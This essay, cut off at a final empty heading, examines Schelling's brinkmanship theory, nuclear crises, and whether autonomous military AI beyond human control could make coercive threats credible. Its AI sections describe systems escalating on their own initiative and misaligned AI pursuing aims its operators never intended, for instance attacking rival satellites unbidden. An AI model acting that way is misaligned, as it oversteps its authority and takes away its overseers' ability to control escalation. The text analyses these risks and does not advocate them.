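# Uncontrollable AI escalation as a threat that leaves something to chance

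## Schelling's idea and what AI forces add to it

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of disaster that the threatener does not fully control. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) introduced the term in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He wanted to explain how one nuclear-armed state can put pressure on another when both know that neither would choose a nuclear war. He proposed that a state can credibly threaten to do things that might lead to such a war, even if it could never credibly threaten to start one.

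During the Cold War, the danger came from false alarms, frightened officers, muddled orders and local fighting that spread. Military artificial intelligence (AI) could become another source. A government could activate forces able to escalate a conflict on their own, then truthfully tell its rival that it could not control what happened next. Few authors have asked directly whether this threat would work, so any answer has to rely heavily on reasoning from Schelling's premises.

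### The threat nobody believes

Strategists distinguish two kinds of coercion. Deterrence uses a threat to stop a rival from acting. Compellence, a term Schelling coined, uses one to make a rival act or undo what it has done. Both depend on credibility, the degree to which the target believes the threatened harm will follow if it does not comply.

A state's threat to defend its own soil is easy to believe. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that no one seems to doubt that federal troops would defend California, whereas some Frenchmen did doubt that American troops would defend France. The doubt grows once the rival has a second-strike capability, meaning it can retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, because a president who carried out a threat of all-out war for an ally's sake would then also be choosing the destruction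 of American cities.

The standard case was West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany, surrounded by far stronger Warsaw Pact armies. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay reassessing Schelling's legacy, describes a memo on the city that Schelling wrote for President Kennedy in 1961. Schelling assumed that an early American threat of full-scale nuclear attack was not credible enough to deter a move against Berlin.

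Vagueness does not make a threat of suicidal retaliation credible. In Schelling's view, a state that says it may or may not retaliate, as it sees fit at the time, admits that it has kept the power to decide. Its rival will guess that, when the moment comes, it will decide against suicide. If the rival goes ahead and the state does not retaliate, the rival will know that its guess was right.

### Schelling's answer

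Schelling's solution was to take the final decision partly out of the threatener's hands. The threat then takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." For Schelling, the uncertainty could come from accident, the influence of a third party, imperfect decision-making machinery, or processes that people do not entirely understand.

Suppose the Soviet Union pressures an American ally. American forces go on alert, which makes them react faster and gives each side more reason to fear that the other will strike first. The chance of a war by mistake goes up, though nobody in Washington has decided to fight. Soviet leaders can see that this danger rises when they press and falls when they stop, which gives them a reason to stop. The threat can work even if the Americans don't want to carry it out. It can also still deter the Soviets after they press on and no war follows,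 because they have learned little about the odds, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette doesn't show that the game is safe.

Schelling's best-known illustration of a threat that leaves something to chance has two climbers roped together on a curved slope above a drop. The slope gets steeper further down, and the ground is uneven enough that neither climber can tell how likely a slip is. A climber who edges down does not mean to fall, but he puts his partner in real danger, which the partner can end by giving way. This is brinkmanship, which means bargaining by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster until one side gives way. If the slope were replaced by a sharp edge with firm footing, a climber could stand right at the brink and frighten nobody, because he would still have to decide to jump, and jumping would kill him too.

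Schelling also used the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver most wants to hold course while the other swerves, but would rather swerve than crash. In the plain version of the game chance plays no part, since a crash happens only if both drivers choose to go straight. Kenneth Payne's essay *AI Arms and Influence*, which applies Schelling's thinking to military AI, describes two ways to win. A driver can steer erratically, so that his opponent cannot count on him to swerve in time, or he can throw the steering wheel out of the window and make sure his opponent sees him do it. Only the erratic steering leaves something to chance. Throwing away the wheel is an extreme case of tying hands, which means making a threat believable by removing or penalising one's own option to back down. If both drivers throw away their wheels,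 they crash.

Governments create this risk through actions, not words alone. In Schelling's example, a government cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. Similarly, a man in a rowing boat who says "row, or I'll drown us both" will not impress his companion, but he may if he starts to rock the boat. Governments do the equivalent when they send troops into a disputed area, bring in new weapons or take on headstrong allies. Each step leaves everyone a little less sure that they can keep the fighting limited.

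This matters more for compellence than for deterrence. To deter a rival, a state can lay a minefield and wait, and the size of the mines doesn't matter if the rival stays out. Compelling a rival usually means starting a danger and sustaining it until the rival acts, while the total risk grows. Starting something certain to end in destruction would be pointless, but a state can bear to start something that carries only a small risk of it.

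The rival also needs a reason to think that giving way will help. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only if it comes with the assurance "and if you stop I won't". Any danger that continues after the rival complies therefore weakens the threat.

### Three threats that look alike

Writers on the subject often conflate three threats that work differently. Suppose a rival is about to cut the road to an isolated allied city.

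The defending government could make a deliberate threat to launch a nuclear attack if the rival cuts the road. The threat's success depends on whether the rival believes the government's leaders would give the order, and the rival has good reason to think they would not.

It could instead set up an automatic threat, using machinery that is certain to launch once the road closes and that no one can switch off. Nikita Khrushchev tried to make such a threat in 1959, when he told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling doubted that the United States should rest its own credibility on that sort of performance. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, accepts that an automatic threat is perfectly credible if the rival can see the machinery and knows that its owner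 cannot interfere. But a warning system sensitive enough to catch every real attack will sometimes react to something harmless, such as a satellite falling back into the atmosphere, and the machinery will then carry out the full threat with no one able to stop it. The threat also cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a doomsday device but has not yet told the Americans about it when an attack sets it off.

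The government could instead threaten only a risk of nuclear war, for example by sending an armoured column up the road, one of Schelling's own examples. The column probably will not bring on a nuclear war, but it might, through a chain of clashes and misreadings that neither government wants. The rival has to weigh that possibility even if it is certain that the defender's leaders would never order a nuclear strike.

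People confuse automatic threats with threats of risk partly because the purest example of a risk threat is a machine. Schelling imagined a little black box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and with some known probability the box sets off total war. Its owner shows the rival that nothing can stop the box until the rival meets the owner's demands. The box automates a lottery, so the threat can be beyond recall and still very unlikely to go off on any given day. Schelling suggested that the more automatic the mechanism, the safer the tactic may be, because the rival gains less by holding out to test the owner's nerve.

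### How much risk is enough

How large does the risk have to be? The target compares two courses. Let W be the value to it of standing firm when no disaster follows, D the value of standing firm when disaster does follow, and C the value of conceding. If the chance of disaster is p, standing firm is worth (1 − p)W + pD on average. The target does better by conceding once that average falls below C, which happens when

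p > (W − C) / (W − D).

The right-hand side is the critical risk, the chance of disaster above which a side does better by giving way than by standing firm. If W = 10, C = 0 and D = −990, the critical risk is 10/1000, or 1%. On these figures, a target that would dismiss a deliberate threat of nuclear war should still give way to a 2% chance of one. Schelling's version sets W at 1, C at 0 and D at −X, so the critical risk is 1/(1 + X), which is also 1% when X = 99.

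The critical risk depends on how much the target would lose by conceding and how bad the disaster would be. If the target would lose 10 by conceding rather than nothing, the critical risk doubles to 2%. If instead the disaster were only a tenth as bad, at about −90, the critical risk would rise to about 10%. A state will therefore tolerate more risk to defend something it values highly than to make a minor gain, and more risk of a conventional war than of a nuclear one.

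The threatener runs the same risk of disaster as the target and has its own critical risk, which depends on what it stands to win and lose. If its payoffs match the target's, neither side can tolerate more risk than the other. If it values winning at 20 while the target values it at 10, and the other figures stay the same, its critical risk is just under 2%. A risk of 1.5% would then be too high for the target but tolerable for the threatener.

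Threats can also fail for reasons unrelated to their size. The message may not get through, or the target may have lost control of its own troops. Schelling modeled this as a fixed chance of failure and found that it puts a ceiling on the risk worth threatening. With the payoffs from the 1% example and a one in ten chance of failure, the threatener comes out ahead on average with any risk between 1% and about 9%. If the chance of failure is six in ten, the ceiling drops to about 0.7%, which is below the 1% needed to move the target, so no threat is worth making. When the ceiling is above that minimum, the best choice is a risk just above the minimum, because adding more danger doesn't make the target more likely to comply. Schelling conceded that this last result depends on a rather special assumption, that the threatener knows the target's breaking point. If the threatener doesn't know it,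 a bigger risk is more likely to work.

How much a state gains from being able to threaten a risk of war, rather than only certain war, depends on the case. In Slantchev's example, the challenger finds war only slightly worse than backing down, with payoffs of 10 for winning, −10 for retreating and −15 for war. Its critical risk, the highest chance of war it will accept before it backs down, is therefore 80%. The defender does not know whether it faces this challenger or a tougher one that will attack regardless. If it can threaten only certain war, it will resist as long as it puts the chance of a tough opponent below 80%. If it can threaten a risk of war, that threshold rises to 83%. Slantchev calls the improvement "not very dramatic", though worth having. The gain is much larger when the stakes are nuclear, because the target's critical risk is then so low that a threat of certain war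 carries a hundred times the risk needed.

However, nobody can measure precisely whether a risk is 1%. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture on how to make costly threats plausible, Daniel Ellsberg (1968) concluded that the payoffs and risks are subjective estimates and that successful blackmail is in the end an art. Schelling makes the same point with his irregular slope. The formula does show what a threatener has to do, which is create enough danger to pass the target's threshold without passing its own. When the disaster is nuclear, the two thresholds may be a percentage point or less apart.

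### What changes with AI forces

An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Its autonomy level is how much it may do before a human must approve or can intervene. At a low level, a person approves every shot. At a higher level, a person watches and can call the system off, and at the highest, the system acts alone. The same scale applies to AI that directs other forces, such as by deciding when to raise an alert or how to respond to an attack. A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims other than those its operators intended.

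Payne's hypothetical Universal Schelling Machine is the closest thing in the literature to Schelling's black box with an AI inside. It can escalate a confrontation by itself. Payne argues that states would feel pressure to build such machines because a battle between fast systems leaves no time for human decisions. Someone who turns the machine on with no way to intervene has given up control. It might or might not escalate, and Payne expects that uncertainty to make an enemy hesitate.

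AI forces could escalate without orders in three ways. The simplest is malfunction. A sensor misreads a harmless object, or a software fault releases a weapon, and the system fires when its operators didn't intend it to and its objectives didn't require it. This is the same kind of accident as a Cold War false alarm, and Schelling's analysis easily covers it.

AI systems on opposing sides can escalate a conflict even when neither malfunctions. Each responds to the other's moves as its designers intended, and the exchange reaches a level no one planned. This is inadvertent escalation, which results from deliberate acts whose effect on the rival was not foreseen. The worry is that no one can say when either machine would back down, because machines do not feel intimidation or fear as people do, and outsiders can see little of how modern AI reaches a decision. Payne does not think, however,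 that two such machines would inevitably fight on to total devastation.

AI initiative is escalation that an AI system chooses because it serves an aim the system is pursuing. For example, a system assigned to protect a fleet might calculate that the fleet will be safest if it blinds the rival's satellites first, and attack them. This requires no malfunction and no machine on the other side. The operators may have supplied the aim without saying clearly enough what the system must not do to achieve it. Payne raises this difficulty about a machine ordered to get its owner's way without devastating the planet, and asks how much escalation is too much. If the operators never intended the aim, the system is also misaligned, and they may not know what it would count as success.

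AI initiative strains Schelling's framework. The roulette wheel in the black box has no aim, but a system with one may be more likely to escalate at some moments than at others because of that aim, and the odds may shift with what the rival does. Payne likens the machine first to the erratic driver and then, once it is running, to the car without a steering wheel. The second comparison seems to go too far, because a car without a steering wheel is certain to go straight on, while Payne's machine may or may not escalate. Its owner has lost control, but the outcome is still uncertain, so it remains a threat of risk.

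Handing that risk to another decision-maker has some precedent. Schelling discussed proposals to make nuclear weapons available to German troops, on the grounds that Germans would be less reluctant than Americans to use them and that Soviet leaders knew it. Slantchev treats this as delegation and mentions letting computers play out the war as a further step. But a German officer would have feared a nuclear war in Germany at least as much as a Soviet officer did. It is an open question whether an AI system would have any comparable reason to stop.

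*Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that in the same few years, Schelling wrote both about exploiting the risk of war and, with Morton Halperin, about using arms control to reduce the danger of a war that neither superpower wanted. The arms control work aimed at crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first.

Opinion on AI forces can divide in the same way. One view is that forces beyond full control would deter a rival, because the rival cannot call a government's bluff when the government no longer decides whether to escalate. Another is that such forces would make crises more dangerous, because they add ways for a war to start and may tempt the rival to attack them early. A third is that the question will hardly arise, because governments value control too much to give it up to make a threat.

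Which of these is right depends on several questions that Schelling could leave aside. One is whether escalation that an AI system chooses for its own ends puts the same kind of pressure on a rival as a random accident. Another is whether a government can adjust autonomy precisely enough to keep the risk high enough to make the rival back down but low enough for the government itself to accept. The rival would also have to believe that the machines could not be stopped, even though every government has reasons to keep a hidden off switch and deny having one. A rival that believed this could still try to destroy the machines first instead of backing away.

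## How well the idea worked in nuclear crises

Any fault in Schelling's theory carries over to a version that relies on AI, so the original needs testing first. Its best-known cases are the crises over Berlin and Cuba. In both, the superpowers made war more likely without wanting one. Political scientists still disagree about whether that danger decided who gave way, which is much harder to establish.

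### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

Khrushchev first threatened the Western position in West Berlin in late 1958. American planners struggled to find a way to defend the city. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* explains that it was unclear what the president would do if the Warsaw Pact destroyed an American division on the autobahn.

In a 1961 memo, Schelling argued that if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should choose targets for the sense of risk they would give Soviet leaders, and should be ready to explode a weapon on Soviet soil as a demonstration. Kennedy read the memo over a weekend that July, and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, noted that it had made a deep impression. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, saw a flaw in the plan. If the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would answer with twelve, until one side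 decided it was better to launch an all-out attack first. The demonstration was supposed to create a limited risk, but the size of that risk would depend partly on how the Soviets replied.

Kennedy never tried it, and the risks he ran over Berlin came from conventional forces. He called up reservists in the summer of 1961. That October, American and Soviet tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie, a crossing between East and West Berlin, after a dispute over whether East German guards could check American officials' papers. A nervous crew could have started a fight that neither government wanted. Both governments pulled their tanks back after private contacts.

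Khrushchev let his deadlines lapse and Western troops stayed in West Berlin, which fits Schelling's theory if the West cared more about keeping its position than Khrushchev did about ending it. However, East Germany had put up the Berlin Wall in August 1961 and stopped its citizens from fleeing to the West. Their flight had been the Soviet side's most urgent problem, so Khrushchev may have had less reason to press on, regardless of the danger.

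### Cuba, 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of the island. Pauly and McDermott's *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (*International Security*, winter 2022/23) describes how Schelling's theory explains what followed. The quarantine pressured the Soviets because someone might open fire, and Khrushchev proved less willing than Kennedy to tolerate the risk.

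Kennedy created that danger on purpose, though he chose the quarantine over an immediate air strike partly to keep control of what happened next. Other dangers arose without his choosing them, as when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's permission. American plans called for bombing the site responsible, but Kennedy held back. The next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

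The private promise complicates the usual story of a victory for one side, because it means both leaders gave something up as the danger grew. The risk therefore seems to have pushed them towards a bargain. It is also doubtful that America's much larger nuclear arsenal decided the outcome. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, argue that at the most dangerous moment Kennedy concluded that seeking an advantage from nuclear superiority was foolish.

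### The dispute over results

Two crises are too few to show whether nuclear threats work, so political scientists have studied larger sets of cases. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy* (2017), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined 210 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001. Several states sometimes made a threat together, so the 210 threats yield 242 pairs of challenger and target. The challenger had nuclear weapons in 49 of those pairs. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted a threat as a success only if the target met every demand and the challenger did not have to use force.

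| Share of threats | Nuclear-armed challengers | Other challengers |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 20% | 32% |
| Came with a show of force | 78% | 74% |
| Concerned territory or leadership | 51% | 72% |

Challengers that had nuclear weapons when their target had none succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 33% for other challengers. Sechser and Fuhrmann then used a statistical model to account for conventional strength, the stakes, past conflict and shows of force. In the model, possessing nuclear weapons lowered the predicted chance of success from 41% to 29%, but the difference was not statistically significant. Counting warheads instead of simple possession didn't change the result.

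The last row of the table counts against one possible explanation, that nuclear states pick harder fights. They made a smaller share of their demands over territory or leadership, the issues states usually care about most. The United States failed to get North Korea to return the USS *Pueblo* in 1968 or Iran to release US embassy staff in 1979, though neither country would have lost much by complying.

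Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that nuclear weapons are useful for self-defence and for little else. The weapons are poorly suited to seizing things, and using them to get a concession would do a state more harm than good. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that brinkmanship could in principle make such threats believable, but they think leaders rarely attempt it because they prefer to keep control.

This test is a limited check on Schelling's idea because it mostly measures whether owning nuclear weapons helps, rather than whether raising the risk of nuclear war helps. One of the failures it counts is the American demand that Serbia stop ethnic cleansing in Kosovo, even though no senior American official is known to have suggested using nuclear weapons in that crisis.

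Cases in which a state actually brandished nuclear weapons are a closer test. Sechser and Fuhrmann studied these separately, and according to a review quoted by the Center for Security Policy Studies (2017), ten of the 19 succeeded. Another chapter of the book, *Brinkmanship Busts*, covers the nine failures. The success rate is more than half, compared with a fifth for nuclear-armed challengers in general, though the reviewer took it as a sign that nuclear weapons give little advantage. The higher rate doesn't prove that the threats worked, because states may brandish nuclear weapons when they already expect to win, and a target may concede for other reasons. But the record is weak support for the view that brinkmanship always fails.

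Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, argues in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) that such threats work for the side with more nuclear weapons. He reasons that a state with the larger arsenal would suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a greater risk of one. Suppose the weaker side has the payoffs from the earlier 1% example, with nuclear war at −990, and the stronger side has the same payoffs except that war is about half as bad, at −490. By Schelling's formula, the stronger side's critical risk is 2%, so any danger between 1% and 2% should make the weaker side give way first.

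Kroenig tested this on 52 entries, each recording how one nuclear-armed state fared against another in a crisis. The entries come from 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, according to the policy site South Asian Voices. He used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effect of nuclear superiority from that of conventional strength and other influences. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, the statistical chapter of his 2018 book *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*, reports that the superior state is over ten times more likely than the inferior one to achieve its basic goals.

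Sechser and Fuhrmann compare nuclear states with non-nuclear ones, while Kroenig asks which of two nuclear states wins, so both could be right. But each side also thinks the other's data are bad. Kroenig took his crises from the established International Crisis Behavior collection. Sechser and Fuhrmann object that about 85% of its entries contain no coercive threat. The collection records a 1964 hostage rescue in the Congo as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although neither superpower was trying to coerce the other.

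Kroenig (2013), in a post on the blog *Duck of Minerva*, replied that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data absurdly imply that weakness helps in coercion. In 10 of 29 versions of their model, having nuclear weapons made a state's threats significantly less successful. But this result could appear even if nuclear weapons do help, because a strong state may demand much more than a weak one would dare to and so be refused more often.

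Kroenig's finding looks fragile. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, treat his 52 entries as 26 disputes, each seen from both sides, and report that the result disappears under other reasonable ways of modelling the data. *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority* finds that the stronger side tends to win only when the two arsenals are of similar size. A state facing a vastly larger arsenal will usually give in before a crisis starts. If it doesn't, giving in would probably threaten its existence too, so it will be very hard to coerce.

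Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that this kind of selection affects both camps. When states can see a crisis coming, unevenly matched pairs tend to avoid it. The pairs that remain are about equally strong and committed, so the outcome depends on what they do during the crisis. Arsenals should matter more when a threat takes the target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), puts the overall success rate of nuclear compellence at 30%. If the same reasoning applies to AI forces, a rival that knows about them and enters a crisis anyway has probably decided that it can bear the risk. Forces that a government activates unexpectedly might have more effect.

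### Kargil, 1999

The Kargil War shows how much these results depend on how scholars classify a case. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year, Pakistani troops crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir, and occupied mountain posts near the Indian town of Kargil. India recaptured many of the posts in about two months of fighting, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure.

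Brinkmanship seems not to have worked for Pakistan in this case, since the fear of nuclear war did not stop India from fighting back. But India kept its forces on its side of the line, which suggests the fear had some effect. A supporter of Kroenig could call the outcome a win for the stronger nuclear power. However, both arsenals were small and new, and India also had stronger conventional forces, so its nuclear weapons may have made little difference.

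*Threading the Needle* (2025), which considers Kargil alongside Berlin and Cuba, favours an explanation based on conventional force. A state can coerce a nuclear rival by threatening a limited battlefield success, provided that the fighting stays below the level at which the rival might use nuclear weapons. Nuclear superiority plays little part in this explanation, and the restraint required makes winning harder, so such cases should be rare. Kargil could not count as a success for India under Sechser and Fuhrmann's rules because India used force, and it is also missing from their list of failed threats by nuclear states. The war therefore does not affect their results, whereas four of Kroenig's 20 crises took place in South Asia.

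### Someone still has to choose

Pauly and McDermott raise a more basic objection, which applies even where a threat appears to have worked. They think that, short of a doomsday machine, less is left to chance than Schelling supposed. In Schelling's picture, a climber who slips falls all the way and takes his partner with him. In theirs, the climber lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt, and can still decide whether to climb back up or jump. Similarly, even if a nuclear weapon went off by accident, there would be no nuclear war until a leader decided to respond.

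There is plenty of evidence that governments can stop a crisis from escalating after a deadly incident. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, an American cruiser shot down an Iranian one in 1988, and American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. All three happened at tense moments, but governments decided against a major war each time.

The same may be true of 1914, the standard example of a war that nobody controlled. In a roundtable on the article by Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), Jacques Hymans recalls the historian Marc Trachtenberg's argument that the German chancellor gave up trying to prevent war in the July crisis, rather than losing control. Other historians dispute this.

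Pauly and McDermott still think brinkmanship carries real risk, and that much of the chance comes from the leaders themselves. A leader who fully controls the weapons may still lose control of himself and escalate out of panic, humiliation or a wish for revenge. He may also misread what the enemy is doing. A rival can't confidently predict this, so it has reason to fear escalation even if every weapon works perfectly. Leaders can also lose control of other people, for example by giving officers advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

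Joshua Rovner, another contributor to the roundtable, doubts that such threats either coerce or cause wars. He points out that leaders who were aggressive with conventional forces have repeatedly held back from using nuclear ones. He adds that relying on possible accidents may suggest weak resolve, because a determined leader would make a clear threat. Pauly and McDermott reply that the net effect is still unclear.

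In the same roundtable, Marika Landau-Wells makes the narrower argument that a mechanical failure could conceivably cause a launch, but that this risk exists with or without a threat and so gives nobody leverage. This is true of a constant risk, but less convincing if the risk rises when forces go on alert and falls when they stand down, because the target can then reduce it by giving way.

### How leaders misjudge the danger

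An accidental risk can influence leaders only if they notice it. Pauly and McDermott identify two biases that make leaders less likely to notice. One is the illusion of control, people's tendency to overestimate their control over events, which is common at the top of hierarchies. A leader with this bias may put forces on alert or send them close to the enemy while underestimating how easily something could go wrong.

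The other bias, identified by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is that leaders see their opponents as more united and disciplined than they are, while expecting those opponents to recognise the divisions on the leaders' own side. Leaders will therefore tend to mistake an accident for a deliberate act, and to disbelieve a government that says it cannot control its forces. As Rovner notes, a reputation for competence makes this kind of threat harder to use.

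Pauly and McDermott put no numbers on these biases, but Schelling's formula suggests that even a moderate misjudgment could ruin the strategy. Suppose the target will yield once it believes the chance of disaster exceeds 1%, and the threatener can tolerate a chance of just under 2%. If the target's estimate is only half the real chance, the real chance has to exceed 2% before the target yields, which is more than the threatener can tolerate. If the threatener also underestimates the chance, it may exceed its own limit without knowing it.

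AI could make both errors worse. McDermott (2026) expects AI to increase misperception and time pressure in nuclear crises. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, expects people to keep believing that they control AI systems as they hand more of their judgment to those systems.

### Accidents inside crises

Defenders of Schelling can reply that leaders did lose control of events, even if they kept the final decision. During the Cuban crisis, a confused American U-2 pilot strayed into Soviet airspace. The American fighters that went up to meet him carried nuclear-tipped missiles under standard alert procedures. American radar crews had hurriedly turned their equipment to face south, which made false alarms more likely, and false warnings of incoming missiles followed.

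Pauly and McDermott cite these incidents and answer that somebody still had a choice after each one. But the fighter pilots were physically able to use a nuclear weapon without the president. To a rival, a pilot who might fire without orders is much like an accident, since neither government can rule it out. So their objection doesn't refute Schelling's theory. It does mean that a threat is convincing only if there is a plausible way for an incident to lead to war despite the leaders' efforts to stop it. An automated launch system would provide one, and Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that it would make nuclear threats more credible, though they call it extremely dangerous and do not recommend it.

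The historical record can't show how large the danger was. If each of Kroenig's 20 crises had carried an independent 1% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all of them without one would have been about 82%. At 5% per crisis it would have been about 36%, and at 10% about 12%. The absence of nuclear war in all 20 is therefore consistent with a risk that a cautious leader might accept and with one several times higher.

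No such record exists for AI forces. The nuclear crises suggest that governments will try to stop an incident from spreading and that rivals will suspect a deliberate act, but they are a poorer guide to what happens after the first incident. When Soviet forces shot down the U-2 over Cuba, Kennedy had time to decide not to retaliate, and the missile that hit the plane could do nothing more. An AI system that attacked to advance its own aim might attack again while leaders were still deciding how to respond.

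## The case that AI forces beyond full control would deter

A supporter of Schelling's strategy could see an advantage in machines that keep fighting while leaders deliberate. If leaders can pause after an incident, a rival can count on them to look for a way out. The rival loses that reassurance if the forces might not wait for orders.

AI forces beyond full control might deter in two ways. A government could deliberately create a risk of uncontrolled escalation to win a particular dispute, or the risk could restrain both sides without either government trying to exploit it. Both depend on fear of the same machines, but they rest on different assumptions.

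### A threat no leader has to carry out

The case that AI forces beyond full control would deter begins with the problem of threats that nobody believes. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recalls the American policy of massive retaliation, announced in 1954, which threatened general nuclear war in response to even minor attacks on allies. Schelling was among those who doubted that this threat was credible, and in 1956 he advised leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat.

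Most methods of tying hands leave considerable room to back out. A government can break an alliance treaty with some damage to its reputation. It can station a small garrison abroad, expecting that the soldiers' deaths would force it to fight, and then decide not to fight. Even an officer with authority to launch nuclear weapons can refuse to do so. In all these cases a person still has to choose nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz build their theory on this weakness, which Pauly and McDermott also found in brinkmanship.

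A computer with launch authority removes that last choice. Unless someone programs it to take the costs into account, it will launch under the conditions its designers set, however ruinous the result. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Reiter's remark that this solves the commitment problem because "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Reiter was explaining the logic of the idea in a book that argues that states avoid tying their hands. The book's chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war.

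In Schwartz and Horowitz's theory, automation makes the target think nuclear use is more likely if it crosses the line, and so more willing to back down. They suggest that the target's leaders can also point to the machine when explaining to voters why they are breaking a promise to fight, and that people who distrust the software may want the crisis over for fear of an accidental launch. The target may also feel more threatened and spend more on its armed forces, but that would hurt the threatener only years later, while the benefit comes during the crisis. Surveys of British voters and legislators gave the theory partial support.

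Even so, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, say that NATO countries should not adopt the practice, because the risks of malfunction, hacking, misplaced trust in computers and escalation are too great, but that governments should prepare for a rival that tries it.

### From automatic launch to AI forces

The system in Schwartz and Horowitz's theory resembles Khrushchev's rockets that would "fly automatically". It launches when its sensors detect a particular act, so if it works properly it leaves little to chance. By contrast, nobody can say whether AI forces beyond full control will escalate. The theory still seems to apply to them, because its central step is about who makes the decision. A rival can work out what a president stands to lose from a war, but that doesn't help it much in predicting what a system will do once the president cannot recall it.

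Suppose a government sends AI-directed ships and drones to defend an ally's islands, with authority to fight for two days without further orders. If the rival lands troops, the machines might only sink the landing craft, or they might also attack the ports the craft came from, which could start a war that ends with the use of nuclear weapons. The rival may be confident that no president would order an attack on its ports, but it cannot be as confident that the machines won't attack them.

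Schwartz and Horowitz require only that the rival give any probability above zero to the claim that the government has lost control. Schelling's formula suggests that this probability must be well above zero. Suppose the rival believes there is a one in five chance that the machines are beyond recall and that, if they are, defiance would lead to nuclear war one time in ten. It then faces a 2% chance of nuclear war, twice the 1% critical risk in the earlier example. If it puts the chance that the machines are beyond recall at one in 50, the risk of war falls to 0.2% and it should press on.

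But a government that really has given up control knows that it has, so it faces the full one in ten chance if the rival presses on. With similar payoffs, it could tolerate only 1% or 2%. The more the rival doubts the claim, the more danger the government has to create to compensate, and the more tempting bluffing becomes.

### The use of seeming not to be in control

Payne uses a self-driving car to show why a little doubt is useful. Jaguar Land Rover's concept car has cartoon-like eyes above the bumper that turn towards a pedestrian about to step into the road. The car relies on other sensors to detect people, and Payne thinks the eyes are there to make the pedestrian unsure that it will stop. If everyone knew that driverless cars always stopped, people would walk out in front of them. Similarly, rivals can take advantage of a government if they know it will always back down in time.

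President Nixon tried to create such doubt about himself with what he called his "madman" theory, but Reiter finds that other governments usually dismiss leaders who pretend to be mad. AI forces might avoid this problem because the doubt is about the machines, so the leader can be visibly calm and sensible. The speed of battle also gives the leader an ordinary military reason for handing over control.

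According to Payne, however, fear of a state's AI forces helps it compel an opponent only if the opponent has not activated its own. If both sides have activated theirs, a frightened leader may decide to give way but find that his own forces keep fighting. The threat therefore works best for a state that is the only one with such forces or the first to activate them.

### Who would want the lever

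AI forces beyond full control would appeal most to a state whose ordinary threats are hard to believe, most clearly one defending an ally. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter (1958) responded to Europe's doubts about American protection by calling for stronger conventional forces. But armies are expensive, and Reiter points out that the American public would not support one on the scale of the Second World War. AI forces stationed with the ally might seem a cheaper solution, because they could escalate without a decision from a distant government that has less at stake.

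However, a defender with less at stake also has a lower critical risk. A state defending an ally therefore needs this kind of threat more than a state defending itself does, but has to keep the danger smaller.

The case is stronger for a state with weaker conventional forces. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, describe two ways such a state could use automation in its nuclear command. It could commit itself by announcing that an attack on its homeland defences would set off nuclear escalation. Or it could increase uncertainty about what would trigger a launch, hoping that a stronger enemy would limit the scale or targets of its attack. They think a state would need a high tolerance for risk to do this. The second approach is closer to Schelling's idea, because the enemy has to worry that actions well short of any announced line could trigger a launch.

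Facing defeat can make a state willing to run such risks. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a government might automate nuclear use if it feared losing its leadership in a first strike, expected AI-driven warfare to defeat it before it could react, or was already losing on the battlefield. Fear for the leadership lay behind the Soviet Union's semi-automatic Perimeter system and proposals for an American equivalent, which aimed to guarantee retaliation. A losing state has a reason to use automation for coercion. If the state in the 1% example would lose 100 rather than nothing by conceding, its critical risk rises from 1% to 11%, so it could threaten a level of risk that an opponent not facing defeat would find intolerable.

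Aggressors as well as defenders could use this kind of threat. It favours whichever side can bear more risk, and that may well be the aggressor. In the scenario that Schwartz and Horowitz put to their British respondents, Russia has invaded Estonia and uses an automated nuclear threat to keep NATO out. If the threat succeeded, it would protect Russia's conquest by deterring a rescue.

### Restraint without a threat

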